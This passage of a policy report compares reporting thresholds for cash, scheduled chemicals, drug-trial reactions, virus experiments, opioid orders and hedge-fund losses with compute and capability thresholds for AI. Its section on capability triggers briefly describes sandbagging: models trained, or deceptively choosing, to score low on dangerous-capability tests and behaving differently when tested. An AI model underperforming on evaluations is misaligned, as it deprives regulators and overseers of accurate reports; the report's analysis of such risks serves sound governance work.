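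Pressure for change has grown since. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements, according to Hill's *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks* (2026). The Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025), require an inflation adjustment every five years. The tracking site BillTrack50 still showed the bill in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

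At the same time, the government has lowered the limit in places where it sees more danger. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. Such orders expire after at most 180 days unless renewed, so FinCEN has to decide at least twice a year whether to keep each local limit, while nothing comparable has forced a decision on the national limit.

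### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare industrial activity involving chemicals that could be used to make them. The treaty sorts the most important of these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by factors such as toxicity and past use in weapons, according to vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

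Schedule 1 contains the chemicals with the closest links to weapons and the fewest peaceful uses. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that countries can acquire them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and that the total may not exceed one tonne at any time. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more commercial uses. For example, thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas, is in part B of Schedule 2. Phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that the plastics industry now uses in large amounts, is in Schedule 3.

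| Group | Declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

All the amounts are per year. Making, processing and using a chemical all count towards the Schedule 2 limit, but only production counts for Schedule 3. The Schedule 2 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty rules, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The declaration limit for Schedule 3 comes from acts.co.za's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and the inspection limit comes from *Thresholds*, by India's chemical weapons authority (NACWC).

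A company reports to its own government, which declares the site to the OPCW. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the government must declare planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins and past activity within 90 days of the year's end. It must declare any site that exceeded the limit in any of the past three years or is expected to in the next, so a single year below the limit doesn't exempt a site.

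Plans can change after the declaration. Suppose a plant expects to make 800 kg of a Schedule 2B chemical next year and has never made more than a tonne. It therefore has nothing to declare. In June, it wins a contract for three tonnes, and its government has to declare the new activity at least five days before it begins. If the treaty relied only on reports of past activity, the OPCW might not learn of the work until the following March. Advance notice is possible because the plant decides how much to make. AI developers can similarly decide how much compute to use, but they can't set a model's capabilities in the same way.

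Sites between the declaration and inspection limits are on record but not routinely inspected. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the declaration limit is a tenth of the inspection limit, according to the British government's guidance *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), so the OPCW can see a site growing before it is large enough to inspect. Above the inspection limit, inspectors decide how often to return based on the quantity of chemicals, how toxic they are and how easily the plant could be converted to weapons production.

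Inspectors can check a declaration by examining records, looking at the equipment and taking samples to find scheduled chemicals that nobody declared. They normally give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for no more than 96 hours. The OPCW can also compare the imports and exports that governments declare. If one country declares that it exported 20 tonnes to another, and the other declares that it imported 12, the OPCW can ask about the difference.

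Such differences are common enough for the OPCW to issue guidance on resolving them. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) includes examples based on common problems in industry declarations, and OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) adds further advice on trade discrepancies. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can be counted in different years.

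Producers could also evade these rules by splitting production. The Schedule 2 limit applies to each plant, so ten plants that each made 900 kg of a Schedule 2B chemical would all stay below one tonne while producing nine tonnes in total. The Schedule 2 rules have no equivalent of a bank's duty to add up linked payments, although national totals may reveal some of the activity. Producers might also dilute the chemical, because mixtures with a low concentration are generally exempt. But the exemption doesn't apply if someone could recover enough of the chemical easily enough to pose a risk.

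Updating the lists is slow. Governments first agreed to change them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they added the Novichok family of nerve agents. Attackers had already used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Using any toxic chemical as a weapon was already illegal, but a chemical that isn't on a list has no declaration limit of its own. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals can still face inspection. This rule covers some of the plants that could switch to making something more dangerous.

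### What makes a quantity workable

A fixed threshold changes in effect when the value of its unit changes. A pound of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1980, but the dollar lost about 86% of its purchasing power between 1972 and 2023, which pushed more ordinary transactions above the cash limit. A FLOP is always one arithmetic operation, but better algorithms achieve more with each one, so a compute threshold drifts in the opposite direction, and more and more capable models can stay below it. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a compute threshold drifts as far in 23 months as the cash limit did in 51 years.

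The amount also has to be related to harm. Toxicologists can test how poisonous a chemical is, which gives regulators a basis for setting very different limits for different chemicals. Under the weapons treaty, the highest declaration limit in the table is 30,000 times the lowest. Cash can't be tested this way, because $11,000 from a drug sale looks the same as $11,000 from a supermarket. Executive Order 14110 was closer to the chemical rules, since it set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one. But compute has no equivalent of a toxicity test, so it is hard to tell whether a thousandth was the right fraction.

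Someone also has to be able to check the figure, though the precision they need depends on how close it is to the limit. A bank can count cash to the dollar. A plant manager may have only a rough estimate of a spill, but that is enough if the spill was clearly ten times the reportable quantity. Similarly, a compute estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three is enough to show that a frontier model is far above the EU's threshold, but not to show whether a developer used twice as much compute as it had forecast.

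## How do other industries handle dangerous properties and unexpected changes?

Some reporting rules depend on how far a result departs from an expectation or an earlier measurement, because not every danger can be listed in advance. A company testing a new drug, for example, can't look up side effects that nobody has seen before, the way a plant manager can look up a chemical's reportable quantity. Four American examples are the rules for drug trials, virus experiments, opioid sales and hedge funds.

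### Side effects missing from the brochure

Before a drug trial, the company running it normally writes an investigator's brochure to tell the participating doctors about the drug's known risks. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a bad reaction is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists it only in a milder or less specific form. For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. A reaction that the brochure mentions only as a risk of similar drugs is also unexpected.

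A reaction therefore counts as "unexpected" if the sponsor had not written it down for this particular drug, even if a pharmacologist had predicted it. The test is easy to check because anyone with the brochure and the patient's records can compare them.

If a reaction is serious and unexpected, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the sponsor must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to the doctors in its trials. A single case can be enough if the condition is rare and drugs are a well-known cause. For a common condition, such as a heart attack in an elderly patient, the sponsor usually has to show that it occurs more often among people taking the drug.

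The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after deciding that a case qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from when it first received the information. The sponsor must review safety information promptly, but a slow decision still delays the start of the 15-day period, as it does under some of the AI rules.

Sponsors must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no patient has been injured and even if another company did the work.

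The rule also requires a sponsor to report any "clinically important increase" in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate in the brochure or trial plan. FDA sets no percentage for this, so the sponsor makes the first medical judgement about which increases count. For example, if the brochure gives a rate of 1% and 200 patients take the drug, the sponsor should expect two cases. Chance alone would produce four or more about 14% of the time, but six or more less than 2% of the time.

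### Why FDA dropped a simpler change trigger

FDA once had a numerical trigger for reporting problems with drugs already on the market. According to FDA, a 1985 rule gave companies 15 working days to report any "significant increase in frequency" of a serious, expected reaction. An increase qualified only if the rate was at least double that of the previous reporting period. The rule was meant to catch harm from changes in medical practice, such as doctors prescribing higher doses or treating sicker patients.

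FDA abolished this duty in 1997. Its *Postmarketing Expedited Adverse Experience Reporting for Human Drug and Licensed Biological Products* (1997) explains that the reports rarely led to regulatory action, and that when they did, other required reports could have revealed the same problem. FDA also wanted to match international practice, which covered rising rates in periodic safety reports. All five public comments supported the change, though companies had an interest in less paperwork.

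The most serious flaw was that companies couldn't measure the rate accurately. Doctors didn't report every case, and reported some months late. Companies estimated the number of patients from sales or production, so a change in warehouse stocks could look like a change in risk. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug in each of two periods, and doctors report 20 cases in the first and 30 in the second. The true rate of reported cases has risen by half. But if pharmacies use up old stock in the second period and the company estimates from its sales that only 75,000 people took the drug, the estimated rate doubles and the company has to report the increase.

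The rule could also raise false alarms when counts were small. If a company's expected count is three cases in every period, the actual count will still at least double from one period to the next more than a fifth of the time. With 30 expected cases, this happens less than 1% of the time. Like a frequently refitted trend line, the rule could also miss a steady rise, because each period became the baseline for the next.

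This is evidence only against change triggers that are badly measured. The FDA's current rule for trials, adopted in 2010, requires sponsors to report a rising rate. In a trial, the sponsor knows how many people took the drug and compares the observed rate with one it wrote down beforehand.

### Too many drug reports

Even a clear definition of "unexpected" has not prevented useless reports. FDA's 2010 rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products*, was partly meant to reduce them, but the number of urgent safety reports per drug application at FDA's cancer office seems to have risen slightly afterward. The office received an average of 17,686 such reports a year between 2006 and 2014. When FDA staff audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015, only 22 (14%) were informative, according to an abstract published by France's cancer institute,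 INCa (2016). RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes the other 86% as uninformative or outside FDA's criteria.

If the same share applied to an average year, the office would have received about 15,000 unhelpful reports. The auditors warned that such reports can make real dangers harder to detect. *Sponsors' and investigative staffs' perceptions of the current investigational new drug safety reporting process* (Perez, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) also describes most reports as still uninformative, although it relies partly on the same audit.

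Doctors must immediately tell the sponsor about every serious event, whether or not the drug seems responsible, according to WCG, a clinical trial services company. The sponsor is then supposed to decide which events FDA needs to see. In WCG's *A Fresh Perspective from the FDA* (2022), FDA's Robert Temple said he thought sponsors sent too many reports partly because they were anxious about failing to report something, though this wasn't the main reason. WCG says FDA issued two more guidance documents on safety reporting in December 2025.

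### A tenfold rise in virus growth

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, tried a numerical trigger for unexpected results in a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. The grant, first awarded in 2014, paid for research into the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. According to The Intercept (2023), it was worth roughly $3.7 million, including nearly $600,000 for the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there combined genes from several natural viruses to make hybrids, then infected mice with them.

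In 2016, NIH asked whether the work fell under a pause on funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more harmful or contagious. EcoHealth replied that this was highly unlikely, but offered to stop work on any hybrid that grew much better than expected and to tell NIH immediately. NIH accepted. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of the grant, the terms for 2018–19 required immediate notice if a virus grew more than one log better than natural strains. One log is a factor of ten, so the condition was

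log₁₀(growth of the new virus / growth of the natural strain) > 1

Even with a clear number and a natural strain for comparison, NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about whether the condition had been met. NIH concluded from EcoHealth's report for that year that it had. EcoHealth objected that the researchers had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which also come from dead and incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by counting infectious viruses. It also said that the hybrids' counts were higher only early in the experiment, with no significant difference by the end, and that the researchers had used few mice and never repeated the experiment.

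The outcome of such a case can depend on which day's measurement is used. If a hybrid has 30 times as many genome copies as the natural strain on the second day and 1.2 times as many on the last day, its lead is about 1.5 logs on the second day and 0.1 on the last. As the auditors describe it, the condition did not specify a day or a method.

The two sides also disagreed about the timing. EcoHealth said it had already described the same experiment in its annual report of April 2018, and that NIH raised no objection when they discussed that report in July. NIH could not tell whether the two experiments were the same, and did not accept that an annual report counted as immediate notice.

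The next annual report was due at the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021. EcoHealth said NIH's online system had locked its staff out after the grant was renewed. The auditors found a draft from July 2019 but no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded it or written to NIH about technical problems. NIH was supposed to follow up within 30 days of the missed deadline but took almost 22 months.

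The inspector general did not judge the science. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report wasn't immediate notice, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should give notice. NIH promised to define this. In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks. EcoHealth forwarded the request but had received no reply when it responded to the audit. NIH said it did not believe either experiment was connected to the virus that caused COVID-19.

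Giving notice would have stopped EcoHealth's experiments with the virus and might have led to a federal review. This gave EcoHealth a reason to interpret an ambiguous result as harmless, though the audit does not establish that EcoHealth did so deliberately.

Federal policy has since moved away from lists of particular pathogens. The White House approved a new policy on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. The word "achieves" extends the ban to dangerous results that the researchers did not intend. Mondaq's summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, lists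 outcomes such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, with no numerical threshold like the one-log condition.

This avoids arguments about whether a virus grew nine or eleven times as well, but it creates arguments about what counts as dangerous. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Institutions must evaluate all their proposed and ongoing life sciences research, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the planned start date, roughly when the agencies' 120 days to issue guidance ran out.

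Laboratory accidents have more definite reporting deadlines. Under the existing guidelines for genetic research, institutions have 30 days to report significant problems to NIH, but must immediately report even a potential exposure in a laboratory at either of the two highest containment levels. NIH (2026) proposed replacing these guidelines with a broader policy and took comments until 19 October.

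### Unusual orders for opioids

Companies that sell controlled drugs to pharmacies must have a system for finding suspicious orders, and must inform the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) when they discover one. Under the regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The regulation doesn't define "normal" or set any numbers, so each company has to choose a baseline.

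One option is to compare a pharmacy's orders with its own past orders. Suppose a wholesaler flags any month in which a pharmacy orders more of a drug than in each of the previous six. If orders vary only at random, the newest month has a one-in-seven chance of being the highest, so a wholesaler with 1,000 such customers would have to look into about 140 flags a month for that drug alone.

The DEA warned wholesalers in December 2007 that a formula based on month-to-month growth would not identify a pharmacy that had placed unusually large orders from the start. Comparing the pharmacy with similar ones would help, but the wholesaler must decide which pharmacies are similar. A pharmacy beside a cancer hospital may have a good reason to order far more opioids than one across town.

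During the opioid epidemic, many wholesalers reported too few suspicious orders. According to a 2017 settlement announcement by the US Department of Justice, McKesson, one of the largest, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013. It reported 16 as suspicious, all connected to one customer it had recently dropped. McKesson agreed to pay $150 million.

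Another wholesaler, Masters Pharmaceutical, had a computer system that held unusual orders for review. Its staff sometimes reduced or deleted a held order, or accepted a pharmacy's explanation without resolving the doubt, and did not report the original order. The DEA revoked the company's licence to distribute controlled drugs. Masters argued that a held order wasn't necessarily suspicious.

In 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the DEA's decision. It held that an order needs only one of the three features to be suspicious, and that an order out of line with a pharmacy's previous six months is unusual in the ordinary sense. A wholesaler could avoid reporting such an order if it investigated and dispelled the suspicion. The ruling left companies less free to build an alarm and then define the orders it flagged as harmless. It may also have given wholesalers a reason to build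 less sensitive alarms, since every flag now creates work and legal risk.

The reports also had to reach someone who could use them. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA's central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies. Most companies sent theirs to local field offices, which did not add them to the database. Congress had already written the three-part definition into law in 2018 and required a central database.

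### Sudden losses at hedge funds

The rule for large hedge funds leaves less to judgement. If a fund loses at least 20% of its value over any ten business days, its manager must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 72 hours, using a confidential form called Form PF. The rule took effect in December 2023 and covers funds worth at least $500 million whose managers run at least $1.5 billion in hedge fund assets. These terms still applied in September 2025, when regulators postponed separate changes to the form by a year so they could review it. The terms may have changed since.

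Large hedge fund managers otherwise file within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so without this rule the SEC might not learn of a collapse in early January until the end of May. The SEC first proposed a one-business-day deadline for urgent reports but gave managers longer in the final rule.

A loss of 20% is not equally surprising for every fund. If a fund's annual volatility is σ, the typical size of its random movement over ten business days is about

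σ × √(10 / 252)

because a year has about 252 trading days. For a fund with 20% volatility, this is 4%, so a 20% loss is five standard deviations and should almost never happen by chance. For one with 80% volatility it is 16%, and about one ten-day period in ten would produce such a loss if returns followed a normal distribution. The SEC uses the same threshold for both because it is looking for losses that could spread to lenders and other funds, and those can be dangerous even if the fund's manager expected them.

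Like a slow chemical leak, a steady decline can go unreported. A fund that lost 15% every ten business days would lose almost half its value in eight weeks without triggering the rule. The rule can also miss losses on assets that rarely trade, because a manager who does not value them every day can carry forward the last price. The fund may then have lost 20% before its own calculations show it.

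### Who benefits from silence?

| | Drug trials | EcoHealth grant | Opioid orders | Hedge funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sponsor's brochure or trial plan | Natural virus strain | Normal orders, as the wholesaler defines them | Fund's recent value |
| What counts | A reaction missing from the brochure or worse than described, or a higher rate | More than tenfold better growth | Unusual size, frequency or pattern | Loss of 20% in ten business days |
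| Clock | 7 days from receipt or 15 from the decision | "Immediately", never clearly defined | On discovery | 72 hours from the event |
| Who decides first | Sponsor | EcoHealth | Wholesaler | Fund manager, using a formula |
| Main known problem | Too many reports | Disputed measurement and late records | Too few reports | Slow losses and old prices |

In all four cases, the organisation that decides whether to report also has something to lose by reporting. Yet drug companies send too many reports and opioid wholesalers sent too few. One likely reason is that reporting has smaller immediate consequences for drug companies. A drug company can usually send a safety report and carry on with the trial, and under the regulation a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. A wholesaler that took a suspicious order seriously could lose the sale and perhaps the customer. EcoHealth would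 have had to stop its experiments with the virus. Four cases can't prove the pattern, especially since the rules also differ in their penalties and in how closely anyone checks.

An AI developer could avoid reporting surprises by forecasting a very wide range, and a drug trial sponsor could similarly list every imaginable side effect so that none would be unexpected. FDA's rule makes this harder because a reaction counts as expected only if the brochure lists it with the same specificity and severity. A brochure full of alarming side effects might also deter doctors from joining the trial. The one-log condition avoided the problem because its baseline was the natural virus, which EcoHealth could not change. A continuous-release range for a chemical plant has a similar advantage, since it is based on the plant's past emissions rather than on predictions.

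A regulator is better able to detect unreported problems if it has another source of information. Wholesalers separately reported their sales of the main opioids to the DEA, so the agency could have looked for surges even when nobody reported a suspicious order. NIH, by contrast, depended on EcoHealth for the Wuhan results, and EcoHealth depended on a foreign laboratory that eventually stopped cooperating.

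## Should the trigger be compute, capability or both?

A regulator can find a second source of information about compute more easily than about an unreleased model's abilities, because cloud companies already bill customers for chips by the hour. This is one reason most AI laws so far start from a compute threshold. Critics think compute is too poor a guide to danger and would rather base the law on what a model can do.

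### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible metrics, from the number of parameters to the number of users. Training compute was the only one they rated "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion, outside verification and correlation with cost. They rated its correlation with risk only "medium", while capability tests got "medium to high". They call the ratings a first pass, and these reflect their judgement rather than measurements.

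The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A regulator can therefore require strong security from the first day of training.

With a given training method, a company also can't reduce compute without weakening the model, but it can lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. A compute trigger also confines the reporting burden to a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicted that only a handful would be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

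The harm from a threshold covering the wrong company depends on the duty it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for registration because a mistake there means only some extra paperwork for a company. A rule that banned certain releases would need much better evidence. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that crude metrics should trigger light duties, such as notices and tests, while more precise metrics should decide the more burdensome ones. They defend compute only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also gives compute and capability thresholds separate functions and concludes that neither can replace the other.

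### Objections to compute

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other number. She also argues that the link between compute and performance is weakening. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The comparison probably overstates this, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. But the trend is real and comes from better algorithms and data.

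Cohere, an AI developer where Hooker headed a research lab, published a shorter version of the argument, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). It contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors can use as a threshold because low weight has a well-established link to harm. With AI, the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both uncertain.

Specialised models show how weak the link between compute and capability can be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that mostly supports such thresholds, describes how researchers told MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler reply that their filter is meant only for general-purpose models. Biological tools typically need about a hundredth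 as much compute as those models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to very many developers.

Heim and Koessler predicted the effect of post-training less well. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Reasoning models soon undercut both views, and a threshold that left out reinforcement learning today would be hard to defend. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, according to Ansari, so it can change a model considerably while barely affecting the total.

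Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that new dangers were likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those had always been the leading language models. GPT-5 also weakens this argument, since it did better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. A threshold can still catch exceptions like this if it is set well below the largest runs, but not if it is set near the record.

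Inference compute is harder to deal with, because a threshold that counted it would depend on how each customer used the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises this problem but also notes that the gains from extra inference compute have limits. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might be unable to make good use of most of it.

### Which way should a threshold move?

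Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that a compute threshold needs updating, but they disagree about whether to lower it to account for better algorithms or raise it to account for larger training runs.

Suppose the United States had kept the 10^26 threshold of October 2023 and wanted to update it in December 2026. If the compute needed for a given result had halved every eight months, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same level of capability. If the largest runs had grown 5× a year, it would have to rise to about 1.6 × 10^28 to keep the same position relative to them. The second figure is more than 4,000 times the first.

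The lower threshold would cover many startups and universities. The higher threshold would leave out models far more capable than any that existed in 2023, which is reasonable only if those models have turned out to be safe or society has learned to cope with them. If the threshold stays the same, a regulator looking for a jump would have to find it among many ordinary notices. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with the roughly 20 that Pistillo and Villalobos counted at the end of 2024.

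A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker suggests setting it at a percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures instead of compute alone. But the number of models above a percentile depends on how many small models are released. A rule covering the top 5% would apply to five models out of 100. If hobbyists then released 900 tiny ones, it would apply to 50, although nothing had changed at the frontier.

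Heim and Koessler mention a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This avoids the percentile problem, but a jump in the record could exempt models that were previously covered. If one company raised the record from 5 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27, and a competitor whose model used 4 × 10^27 FLOP would no longer have any duties. Using the record from a year earlier would give the regulator time to respond.

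If officials update the threshold themselves, the law should set a date for them to do it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a definite interval for doing so. Without a set date, a threshold can go unchanged for decades, as the cash-reporting limit has since 1972.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold rewards companies for finding ways to use less compute. That is true, but companies already save a lot of money this way, and the extra incentive probably matters only to those close to the threshold.

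### The case for capability, and its problems

A capability-based trigger avoids most of these problems because it applies regardless of how a model gained an ability. If the law requires a report on any model that can break into well-defended networks, the duty is the same whether the ability came from a huge training run, a clever algorithm or a larger teacher model. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier California AI bill, in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later, he signed SB 53, which still uses a compute threshold.

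The main difficulty with a capability trigger is that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. Even after 100 failures in a row, a model's true success rate could be as high as 3%, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts might succeed about 30 times. Testers also can't look for skills that nobody has thought of, and a benchmark stops being useful as a warning once models get nearly everything right.

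The developer can also influence the result of a capability test in many ways. It can choose an easier test, stop trying to improve the prompt, or test the model before the last stage of training. It can train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills, and a deceptive model might do badly on purpose without any instruction. Researchers call both sandbagging. Because there is no standard testing method, a developer could get a low score in good faith, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference.

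Regulators can reduce these risks. Heim and Koessler recommend testing models with fine-tuning and other improvements to bring out as much of their ability as possible. A regulator could fix the tools and number of attempts in advance, keep some questions secret and have outside testers repeat part of the work. It could also compare the scores a company files with the scores it advertises. A company that reported 60% to the government and 80% to customers on the same test would have to explain the difference. That check is much less useful for skills such as weapons design, which companies don't advertise.

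All this takes expertise and access. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* suggests that until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. Britain's AI Security Institute has since tested leading models for hacking ability, so the argument is now weaker for hacking risks. It still applies to governments without such an institute.

An alternative is to combine both measures in a single number, called effective compute. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As algorithms improved, the amount of compute needed to reach this threshold would have fallen. But a developer would have had to predict the model's scores before training and guess which benchmarks a court would accept.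 The final bill did not include this test. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for similar reasons, though they consider it useful inside companies.

### Comparison with other industries

Chemical and cash rules resemble compute thresholds, while the rule on unexpected drug reactions is closer to a capability-based trigger.

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Chemical releases | Cash transactions | Drug-trial reactions |
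|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | FLOP | Test score or danger level | Pounds in 24 hours | Dollars in a day | A serious reaction missing from the brochure |
| Link to harm | Loose and changing | Closer, but depends on users and defences | Close for a given substance | Weak | Close, if the drug caused it |
| Earliest warning | Before training | After some training | When someone notices the release | After the transaction | After an animal study or a patient's illness |
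| Outside checks | Cloud bills, chip and power records | Repeat tests, if the developer gives access | Inspections and plant records | The bank reports on its customer | Doctors and patient records |
| Evasion | Distillation, more computation per answer | Easy tests, deliberately low scores | Slow leaks | Splitting payments | A very long list of expected reactions |
| False alarms | Ordinary frontier models | Lucky scores, changes in the test | Routine releases, unless the plant uses the reduced procedure | Millions of lawful transactions | Most of the reports in FDA's audit |
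| Updating | Frequent, in a disputed direction | New tests as models master old ones | Seldom needed for a known substance | Limit unchanged since 1972 | Sponsor revises the brochure |

The chemical analogy fails on the last row of the table. An AI regulator can't leave a compute threshold unchanged for decades, as the Environmental Protection Agency can with a reportable quantity for chlorine, because developers get more capability from the same number of FLOPs each year.

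Capability thresholds can also go out of date, but for a different reason. If network operators fix most of the flaws that a model can exploit, the same hacking skill does less damage and the threshold could reasonably rise. Capability testing is also harder than chemical testing in one respect, because a model, unlike chlorine, may behave differently when someone is testing it.

In cash reporting, the bank files the report, so the customer can't prevent it by staying silent. AI rules could copy this advantage. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a similar role for cloud companies, which would monitor how much compute customers use and identify those approaching a threshold. This would help detect companies that split their training to stay below the threshold, provided that cloud companies could combine their records. It would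 not help with developers that own their chips.

### Thresholds based on spending

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold in dollars, either for one model or for a whole company. SB 1047 combined a per-model dollar threshold with a compute threshold. It would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the computing cost more than $100 million. As chips became cheaper, the cost condition would have kept smaller companies outside the bill's scope.

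The assumed rental price of chips can determine whether a training run exceeds the bill's cost limit. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost about $117 million and exceed the limit. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, so the law would have to specify how to value their use.

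A dollar threshold for one model also goes out of date faster than a FLOP threshold, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the effective compute that fits under a $100 million threshold grows nearly fourfold each year, compared with 2.8-fold under a fixed FLOP threshold.

A company-wide threshold avoids some of these problems. Suppose a law covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI would have been far above the limit in 2024, when it spent about $5 billion on research compute alone. OpenAI's duties under the law would have applied to GPT-5 regardless of how much compute the final training run used. The spending total would also include experiments, synthetic data and unreleased teacher models, which a compute count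 for a single model can miss. The law would also cover a newcomer with a lot of investment but little revenue, which the revenue tests in the state laws would exclude.

Accountants already check company spending, though usually too late to give a warning. A large company would have to separate AI research from its other work, and it might try to move some costs to a subsidiary or partner. A small company with a much better algorithm could stay below the threshold. Spending is also a poor sign of a jump, because a company can double its budget and learn little, or make a breakthrough with its existing budget. A spending threshold is therefore better for deciding which companies have duties than for deciding when they must report.

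### A two-stage rule

A rule can also use compute and capability in sequence. It would first use compute to identify which developers must test their models and forecast the results. It would then compare the results with the forecasts to identify which of those developers must report. This adds the change trigger that current laws lack.

Suppose the rule applies to any run larger than a tenth of the field's record a year earlier. The regulator knows from confidential filings that this record was 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. In February 2027, a developer plans a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This is no more than the trend would predict, so compute alone gives no sign of a jump. But the run is well above the threshold, and the developer therefore has four duties:

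1. Before training, it tells the regulator how much compute it plans to use, with separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning.
2. It files a forecast for each required test. The forecast includes a central estimate, an upper limit with only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and the tools and attempts allowed.
3. It tests the model after pre-training and again after reinforcement learning, before employees use it in their own research.
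4. It reports any result above the upper limit.

One of the tests consists of 200 hacking tasks. The developer's previous model, tested six months earlier, solved 40% of them. The developer forecasts 55% for the new one, with an upper limit of 68%. The new model solves 74%, so the developer has to report it.

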